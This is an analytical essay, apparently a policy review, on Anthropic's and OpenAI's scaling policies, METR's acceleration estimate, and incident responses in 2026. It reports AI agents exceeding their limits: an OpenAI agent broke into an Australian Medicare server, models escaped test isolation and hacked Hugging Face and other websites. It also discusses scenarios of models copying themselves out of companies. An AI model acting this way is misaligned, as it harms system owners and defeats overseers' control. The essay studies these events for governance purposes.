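That investigation led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

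METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, though it thought multiples near 1.3 or 3 were also plausible. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

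Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

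Many outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up, partly because they see only released models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The released models alone leave that possibility open.

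METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone, which was enough for all of them to forecast fully superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

On these numbers, the two comparisons in the pace test give different answers. Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as it did in the past, which is roughly enough to meet the threshold, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help, which falls short. Cotra summarised the test as a comparison with the fastest past pace and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Someone who gave more weight to the comparison with a world without AI could have disagreed based on the same report.

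Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a serious reason, since a safety report shouldn't publish methods for doubling the pace of AI progress. METR could list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and freely state its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

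### Eight days in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its determination appeared in the filings for the sale. In its original filing of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had happened before. The amendment also warned that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

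Eight days later, Anthropic filed a second amendment. According to Zinner, the company now wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

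METR had published its two documents between these filings, but it may not deserve the credit. Anthropic had reviewed METR's findings in order to redact them, so it probably knew the main results when it wrote "imminently". METR's work may still have made it harder for the company to wait.

On 9 November, the day before the determination, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the determination because Anthropic was assessing a single model in the card, while the pace test measures the speed of improvement between models. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects.

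Acting on expectations is sensible here. A rise in test scores reflects research that has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend learns about the acceleration late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and outsiders have not seen the evidence on which Anthropic's conclusion mainly rests. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. Forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish.

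### What the threshold required

Anthropic's plan for this threshold is still the set of projects it listed in February, which range from security research to externally reviewed reports. In one, Anthropic will use AI to search its central records of development work for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.

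The policy does not specify how much of this work must be complete when Anthropic reaches the threshold, or what happens if the work is unfinished. It also does not require a pause, a delay to the next model or a limit on how much research Anthropic's staff hand over to Claude. The old policy would at least have required protection against theft by states.

Neither of Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay is likely to apply. One depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October that its business would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this is unlikely to find clear evidence that no rival is close. The other promise lapses if even one competitor with such a model lacks a convincing case for safety.

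It is unclear whether Anthropic must now have an outside review. The rule requiring one applies when a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model. Its separate plan for the threshold promises a disinterested outside reviewer, so Anthropic would find it hard to justify skipping the review. It could settle the question by stating that the rule now applies. Under that rule, reviewers would see nearly everything and could publish their criticisms, but not confidential details.

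The policy also did not require a public announcement. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold, but these can be up to six months apart. Counting from 14 August, the next one is due by 14 February 2027, three months after the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Without the share sale, the public might have had to wait for the next Risk Report.

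Anthropic declared one goal in the plan complete on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the biological weapons filters. The company compared this system with its bug bounties from April to September. This is real progress, but outperforming bounty hunters is a modest standard for this threshold, where Anthropic recommends that developers withstand users backed by the most capable states.

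In its 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue, but that version has no higher threshold for automated research, so it does not specify what the company would do if the pace tripled.

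### The critics

On 18 November, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also wrote that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Future of Life Institute promoted the criticism in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, announced that it had signed in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

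Anthropic announced and explained the withdrawal of its pause commitment in February, so it is unfair to say that it acted quietly then. The description fits November better, when readers had to compare versions of a share prospectus to learn that the company had met one of its most serious thresholds. The charge that Anthropic is racing is harder to answer, because the company describes recursive self-improvement as a danger in its safety policy and as a commercial necessity in its prospectus. Its investors can therefore welcome the same event that alarms its safety staff.

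In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers holding it back at signs of trouble, either by choice or because they have to. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow down alone, which is consistent with the collective-action argument it made in February. The signatories did not specify what Anthropic should have done when it reached the threshold, so their statement is more useful as a judgement of the company's character than as an alternative policy.

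### Gate, warning or improvisation

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the day before it determined whether the threshold had been reached, and its policy did not make any later release, internal deployment or training run depend on the result. A company can reasonably decide not to stop at this point, especially since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it should not then expect outsiders to treat the threshold as a limit.

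METR's term "early warning" fits better, and the policy had some success by that standard. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was certain, on evidence that it could easily have called inconclusive. It had little to lose by doing so under the new policy, but the old one could have forced it to stop, which would have given its executives a strong incentive to keep finding the factor slightly below two. This supports the argument that thresholds with severe consequences discourage honesty. It also makes the declaration weak evidence of restraint, because the company gave up nothing to make it.

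The determination may have come late as a warning, though. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July. If it had, almost four months passed before the determination, which at double the normal pace is nearly eight months of ordinary progress. Such warnings may also become harder to give. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

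Anthropic partly improvised its response. It had a list of projects and had completed one, but it began evaluating the implications only after it had met the threshold, even though it had spent months refining the definition and had warned that the moment might be imminent. The policy contained no guidance for cloud providers, governments or other developers on how to respond, and the filing included no date or size of acceleration for them to plan around. When Anthropic rewrote the definition in July, it could also have specified whom it would tell and which uses of Claude in its own research it would restrict in the first month after meeting the threshold.

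## Responding when harm crosses hazards or companies

Anthropic's table of thresholds included automated research, but other dangers start in one of the table's categories and end in another, or don't fit any of them.

Companies sort their policies by hazard because testing needs specialists. Biologists can judge a model's help with a pathogen, security engineers can judge its hacking, and each group needs a question it can answer. Both groups would be right to pass a model that cannot break into well-defended systems and gives novices no useful help with pathogens. But the same model might still be able to break into a poorly defended research laboratory and switch off the alarms that warn staff of a containment failure. Neither group would have asked both what the laboratory stored and who could reach its alarms. Mengesha has this kind of gap in mind when he describes the policies' mechanisms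 as "internally focused and siloed by hazard category".

### Small risks, added up

Risks that each fall within a company's limit can combine into a much larger one. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1 per cent chance a year of a catastrophe from each hazard, and puts hacking, biology and loss of control at 0.8 per cent each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.992³, or about 2.4 per cent. For ten such companies, with thirty independent risks between them, it is 1 − 0.992³⁰, or about 21 per cent, although every company has stayed within its limit.

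Anthropic rates risks with words such as "low", which are even harder to add up. Its Risk Reports must include an overall assessment as well as one for each threat, so somebody at Anthropic has to consider the equivalent of the 2.4 per cent. None of the policies makes anyone responsible for working out the 21 per cent, the combined risk across companies. Anthropic has to compare itself with its competitors when it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead in a dangerous industry, but that comparison doesn't give the companies' combined risk.

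The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the risks are independent. Considering only the hacking and biological risks at one company, suppose that a cyber catastrophe raises the chance of a biological one in the same year to 30 per cent, perhaps because laboratories and hospitals lose their computers. The effect depends on whether the biologists' estimate of 0.8 per cent already includes outbreaks that begin with a cyberattack. If they test only biology, they seem more likely to have assumed that the computers would keep working.

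| Chance per year | No link between the hazards | Linked, and the biologists included cyberattacks | Linked, and the biologists assumed working computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological catastrophe | 0.80% | 0.80% | 1.03% |
| At least one catastrophe | 1.59% | 1.36% | 1.59% |
| Both in the same year | 0.006% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

In the last column, biology is over the company's limit even though neither team has made a mistake in its own field. The link does not raise the chance of at least one catastrophe, and can lower it, because the two disasters overlap more often. But it makes a double catastrophe more frequent, from about once in 15,600 years to about once in 420. A company that counted only how often things go wrong would miss this increase, which matters a great deal to a hospital that would have to treat an outbreak without its records.

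Links between companies have a similar effect. If each of the three hazards strikes either all ten companies or none, the chance of a bad year falls from 21 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but in a bad year all ten fail together. The average number of failures does not change.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies share weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that models in one of its evaluations had gained unintended internet access 141,006 times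 and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Both companies had trusted a test environment that was less isolated than they thought. However, they did not need a shared crisis plan for OpenAI's accident to lead Anthropic to discover its own.

The policies have rules for when another company falls short, but these mostly loosen protections. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's old exception for careless rivals was conditional and transparent, as he wants such rules to be, but it relaxed commitments and did nothing to limit the harm. OpenAI still has a similar rule. Anthropic now promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, which is an improvement, but that clause applies when a competitor does well rather than when one fails. If a flaw in one company's safeguards came to light, the others would probably want to check for the same flaw that week, but no rule requires them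 to.

### Four scenarios and the current texts

Mengesha gives four examples of events for which he thinks the policies lack triggers and response plans. Companies have since revised several of the policies he cites, so his examples need checking against the current versions.

One example is a cyberattack that undermines biosafety in research laboratories. The table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP has no row for cyberattacks. Its row on known biological weapons might apply if somebody used a model to steal a pathogen, since it covers obtaining weapons as well as making them, but it would not apply if an attack on a laboratory's computers caused an accidental leak. OpenAI does track cyberattacks, so its leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, would have to approve safeguards before releasing a model that crossed its cyber threshold. That requirement depends on the model's abilities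 and applies before any harm occurs. If the laboratory's alarms later failed, OpenAI's framework would require nothing further, and neither company's policy assigns anyone to warn the laboratory or the health authorities.

Criminals who used AI agents on a large scale might also meet OpenAI's cyber threshold, provided their crimes involved hacking. Fraud or blackmail by email would not count. If agents cheated a million people out of $5,000 each, the total loss of $5 billion would be enormous, but still a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI treats as severe. The criminals could also spread the work over several companies' models, so that each company saw only part of it. The staff who enforce a company's usage rules would act first, by closing accounts. The police would learn of the crimes if the company or a victim reported them.

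Mengesha also imagines a model that copies itself out of the company but then fails to improve itself any further. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own automatically required stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought abilities at the level it had first described needed ASL-3 protection. The current table has no row for self-copying, though a model that could do it might still fall under the row for misaligned systems. Anthropic's August Risk Report also treats escape as one of eight routes to catastrophe. The Decoder reported that autonomous replication is only a research category at OpenAI. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has risk tiers for loss of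 control.

These rules all concern whether a model could escape. After a model escapes or its weights are stolen, only a cloud provider may be able to stop the copy. An escaped copy that was not getting smarter would be especially hard to handle, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was an emergency. Mengesha expects gridlock when the parties cannot agree on basic assumptions, and this scenario seems the most likely of the four to cause it. Mowshowitz thinks it would be quite bad if Anthropic's Model 2 escaped, and calls the company's case for limiting the damage "very hand-wavy".

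The RSP does not make clear who would be told if a model escaped. Anthropic must promptly tell its board about a confirmed policy breach that poses a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. But a model could escape without anyone breaching the policy. If the escape convinced Anthropic that the model was significantly more dangerous than those it had already analysed, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days. Otherwise, the public might have to wait up to six months for the next Risk Report.

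Psychological harm to vulnerable users, Mengesha's remaining example, is the furthest from what these policies cover. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it moved the subject to its terms of service. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and watch for violations after release. A persuasion threshold would have fit poorly anyway, because a person can be harmed by months of conversation with a chatbot that is not trying to persuade them of anything. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, which is closer to this kind of harm, while Anthropic leaves the subject to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. The first warnings would probably come from doctors and families, and neither company's scaling policy has a way for their reports to trigger action.

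Mengesha is therefore mostly right about the triggers, although OpenAI's legal framework has narrowed two of the gaps. His argument about the response is even stronger, because where a trigger exists, it leads to a decision about the company's own model, and people outside the company have to find out for themselves what has happened.

### Other rules for other harms

The companies can fairly reply that they never meant these policies to cover everything. Anthropic writes that the RSP "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it described the framework as one part of a "wider safety stack". Mowshowitz quotes that passage and finds it unconvincing.

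Anthropic and OpenAI are right that a release rule covering email fraud, lonely users and laboratory alarms would be very hard to apply. If a chatbot is harming some users, the people who design its behaviour can help them far more than the people who guard its weights. OpenAI also has incident procedures. Its November post on managing frontier risk has a section on incident response and disclosure, and its September safety case guidelines cover investigations of misaligned behaviour.

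This reply puts a burden on the companies, though. If another procedure covers an event, they need to tell outsiders what triggers it and whom they will notify. A hospital or a cloud provider cannot plan around a procedure known only inside the company, even if it works very well.

A list of hazards can also make a company too confident about hazards that aren't on the list. Mowshowitz argues that because Anthropic prepared for eight specific routes to catastrophe, its success in dealing with them is poor evidence of how it would deal with a ninth. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without filters had access through a route nobody had listed. Two events in 2026 show how the companies' other procedures performed when the scaling policies were of little use.

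### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Between four and five in the morning, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

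Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety officials heard about the breach nine days later.

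The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine within the Australian government. The first delay is understandable, since the company had to find one break-in among billions of runs. The second is much harder to excuse, because for at least four weeks OpenAI's security team had a record of a flaw in a government server that the people running the server apparently did not know about.

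OpenAI's scaling policy required very little here. The harm was far below the framework's definition of severe. The rule for High models governs deployment and does not cover what OpenAI tells the owner of a system that one of its agents has broken into. The rule for Critical models extends to development, but it concerns safeguards rather than notification, and OpenAI first designated a model as Critical on 1 September, more than ten weeks after the breach. The Frontier Governance Framework has a section on external reporting, but OpenAI wrote it to fit legal requirements such as California's and the European Union's, and incident-reporting laws differ between countries.

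OpenAI fell back on the procedure security researchers use to report flaws they find in other people's systems, although its agent had also used the flaw to get in. It emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address where Services Australia receives tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

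The email was fairly good. OpenAI explained that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling Services Australia, since the agency might otherwise never have found out. But OpenAI could have given a senior official the same information by telephone on the first day.

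Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also reported that the breach might have affected three other government systems. Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

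The breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and Australia now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Mengesha notes that many researchers expect strict measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. Australia had such an incident with little apparent harm. But the government built its response after the event, and the case was about as simple as a cross-company incident can be, with one AI company, one agency and no known victims. If the agent had disrupted payments to hospitals, a message in a public inbox would have been a very poor way to start the response.

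### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, which governments are adopting because future quantum computers could break older methods, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

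Anthropic's RSP had no cyber threshold, so it required no response. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack may count as Critical, which would call for stronger safeguards on the model. But restricting access to a model does not stop others from finding the same mathematical weakness. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

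A serious break in common cryptography would also link hazards. Banks and hospitals depend on this cryptography, and AI companies probably use some of the same methods to protect their model weights. The protections in Anthropic's biology row include security against theft, so a discovery in mathematics could weaken a safeguard against biological weapons at several companies at once. Nobody has shown that the new findings do this, but a biologist checking the filters would have no reason to consider the possibility.

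The companies handled the technical side well, judging by their own account. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. Both are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

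They will also move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The US government has set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for its most important systems and given agencies until 2035 to finish. Speed matters even without an immediate threat because, as the National Security Agency (NSA) warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

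Public communication went much worse. A few days before the government's first announcement, Anthropic had published research on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, after sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum methods immediately. Readers could easily conclude that AI had just weakened the standards they were being told to adopt. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research.

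The NSA's guidance added to the confusion by telling operators to remove several encryption methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. None of these methods is approved for US national security systems, and the NSA did not say that anyone had broken them, but worried readers could miss both points. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that by 3 December experts were urging calm and stressing that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The same day, ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had jointly endorsed the government's advice. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and describes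 fears online that banks were only days or weeks from being vulnerable.

Some of the vagueness was sensible, because naming the affected algorithms would have told attackers where to look. It also means that an ordinary company with a hundred systems to replace does not know which to replace first. But the joint statement of 5 December also explained that the new weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier papers. That explanation would have been of little use to an attacker, and publishing it on 2 December would have removed much of the confusion. The companies were consulting the government on timing, so outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for the three-day gap.

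The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders also cannot check how quickly they acted because the companies have withheld the exact discovery dates. In the Medicare case, the public learned about the four-week delay between OpenAI's record and its email only because a senator asked for the documents. The joint statement mentions reports only to the US government, so other countries, whose networks the cryptography also protects, presumably had to rely on the US to pass on the news.

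The scaling policies contributed little to either response, and the companies improvised much of what they did, which fits Mengesha's prediction of ad hoc responses. The cryptography case still went considerably better, for reasons that have little to do with how well the companies' policies were written. Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately test models for cryptographic ability, so they recognised what they had found. Cryptographers have long treated attempts to break their systems as a normal part of the work, and the NSA was an obvious agency to tell. In the other case, OpenAI was not looking for a break-in at an Australian health agency and had no obvious person to call when it found one.

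The companies' reply about other procedures is therefore strongest where another profession has spent decades building them. Security researchers know how to report a flaw, and epidemiologists know how to report an outbreak. Nobody has comparable experience with a copy of a model running on rented servers, or with a cyberattack that has turned into a biosafety emergency, so a company facing either would have to work out whom to call while the harm was spreading.

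## Agreeing on responses before a crisis

Companies and governments could agree on much of their response before a crisis, but they disagree about which disasters are likely. Flood engineers and climate planners face a similar problem, which they call deep uncertainty: the people involved cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and pick the best plan for it. *Beyond hazards and sectors* (Mikaelsson, Crouse and colleagues, 2026) calls this "predict-then-act". It doesn't work if the parties cannot agree on a forecast.

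### A plan that can change course

Mengesha recommends an alternative called robust decision making. Planners test several candidate plans against hundreds of plausible futures and look for those in which each plan does badly. They then revise the plan or choose another that does tolerably well in most of the futures.

Suppose a developer suspects that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers. The table gives invented costs for three plans in three possible futures. An optimist thinks 99 per cent of such alarms are false and splits the remaining 1 per cent equally between the other two futures. A pessimist gives fast-spreading copies an 80 per cent chance and splits the rest the same way.

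| Plan | False alarm | One copy, spreading slowly | Many copies, spreading fast | Optimist's average | Pessimist's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down every suspect server at once | 40 | 45 | 60 | 40.1 | 56.5 |
| Wait for confirmation | 0 | 50 | 300 | 1.8 | 245 |
| Isolate suspect servers, and shut down more if another copy appears | 5 | 20 | 90 | 5.5 | 74.5 |

The optimist prefers to wait and the pessimist prefers an immediate shutdown. They can agree on the staged plan without settling the odds, because it is the second choice of both and each much prefers it to the other's favourite. The staged plan does at most 30 units worse than the best plan for whichever future occurs, compared with up to 40 for an immediate shutdown and up to 240 for waiting.

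Planners then look for cases where the plan that came out best would do badly. If copies were spreading fast and nobody noticed the second copy for a day, the staged plan might lead to a loss of 200, compared with 70 for an immediate shutdown. The staged plan depends on finding further copies quickly, so the planners might add a search of other providers' servers to the first hour's work. They can agree on this change even if they disagree about how likely a late discovery is.

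A related method, adaptive pathways, deals with changes over time. Planners choose a first action, work out what would make it fail, and decide what they would do next. They also choose an indicator to watch and the level at which they will switch, leaving enough time to prepare the next action. If preparation takes six months and the danger doubles every three months, they have to begin when the danger is a quarter of what the first action can handle. Under London's long-term plan for tidal flooding, for example, engineers track sea level and other indicators, and can bring major works forward or delay them.

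As a middle course between a rigid rule and improvisation, a company can decide in advance which signs to watch for and how it would respond to each. A cloud provider can then know what the company would do in each case, even if nobody can predict which case will occur. For automated research, Anthropic defined the sign in great detail but hardly specified what would follow.

People using these methods still have to choose the futures and estimate the costs, and they can't test a plan against a future nobody has imagined. Climate planners have also found it hard to act on this kind of thinking. Mikaelsson and colleagues reviewed plans from Europe, Southeast Asia and the United States and interviewed 21 officials and specialists. The plans increasingly discussed risks that spread between sectors, but the routines behind everyday decisions were still mostly organised by hazard and sector. AI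 companies that adopt the methods could easily have the same difficulty.

### A game with a hidden threshold

Even people who want to avoid a disaster may not pay enough to prevent it. As evidence, Mengesha cites an experiment from *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), which put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose their own money.

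Ten groups played each of five versions. In one, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the threshold at random after they had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone saw the pledges, but nobody had to keep them.

The width of the range changes what a selfish student should do. Suppose the group is about to reach the top of the range, and one student considers holding back a €1 chip. She would gain €0.95, because she keeps €1 but loses the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds a 1 in 10 chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so she should contribute it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added chance is 1 in 20 and the average loss is €0.75, so she should keep it. The gain equals the average loss at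 a width of about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95).

| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 1 had about a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

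Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Mengesha overstates the result when he writes that cooperation collapses if either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg tested only uncertainty about location, and they cite earlier work suggesting that uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be might still cooperate to avoid it.

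Better warnings can help, but they may come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five, contributing tokens to reach a threshold. Some groups started out expecting the threshold to be between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They contributed much more after the warning, but over the whole game they did not give significantly more than groups told only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 from the start. The warning improved their chances of reaching the 100 tokens they had originally expected to need, but it may not have been enough to get them to 150.

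The results apply only partly to AI companies. The students shared the loss equally, whereas a company whose model caused a disaster would probably bear only part of the loss, which makes holding back more tempting. But companies deal with one another for years and can face lawsuits and regulators, while the students played for real money only once.

The pledges are the most relevant part for Mengesha, who wants companies to tell one another what they would do in a crisis. The students did something similar, but most broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Exchanging plans should work better when everyone wants the same outcome and only needs to know who will do what. For example, a developer and a cloud provider that both want to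 switch off an escaped model have little reason to mislead each other. But paying for standby staff years in advance is much closer to the students' problem.

### Three arrangements with a record

Mengesha takes three models from other fields: a duty to give notice by a deadline, a common scale of severity, and a lead agency for each sector. All three have been useful, but none has worked reliably under pressure.

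The International Health Regulations, which took effect in their current form in 2007, bind almost every country. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. It then has another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Officials therefore do not have to agree on how bad the outbreak will become before they report it. AI companies could easily copy this feature.

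The deadlines have not ensured a quick response. The WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August, when nearly a thousand people had died. At the end of 2019, its staff first learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website, not from a formal notification by China. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little during February. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, describes the global response to COVID-19 as "reactive improvisation rather than coordinated strategy".

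Prompt reporting can also harm whoever reports. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. An AI company that expected to lose its customers after reporting an escaped model would have a similar reason to delay its report and spend another week checking the evidence.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, gives specialists and the public a common vocabulary. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. But a rating can take time. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to level 5 after six days and to level 7 in April. The authorities could begin evacuating people on the first day because the evacuation did not depend on the rating. An AI crisis plan should likewise keep emergency responses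 separate from severity ratings.

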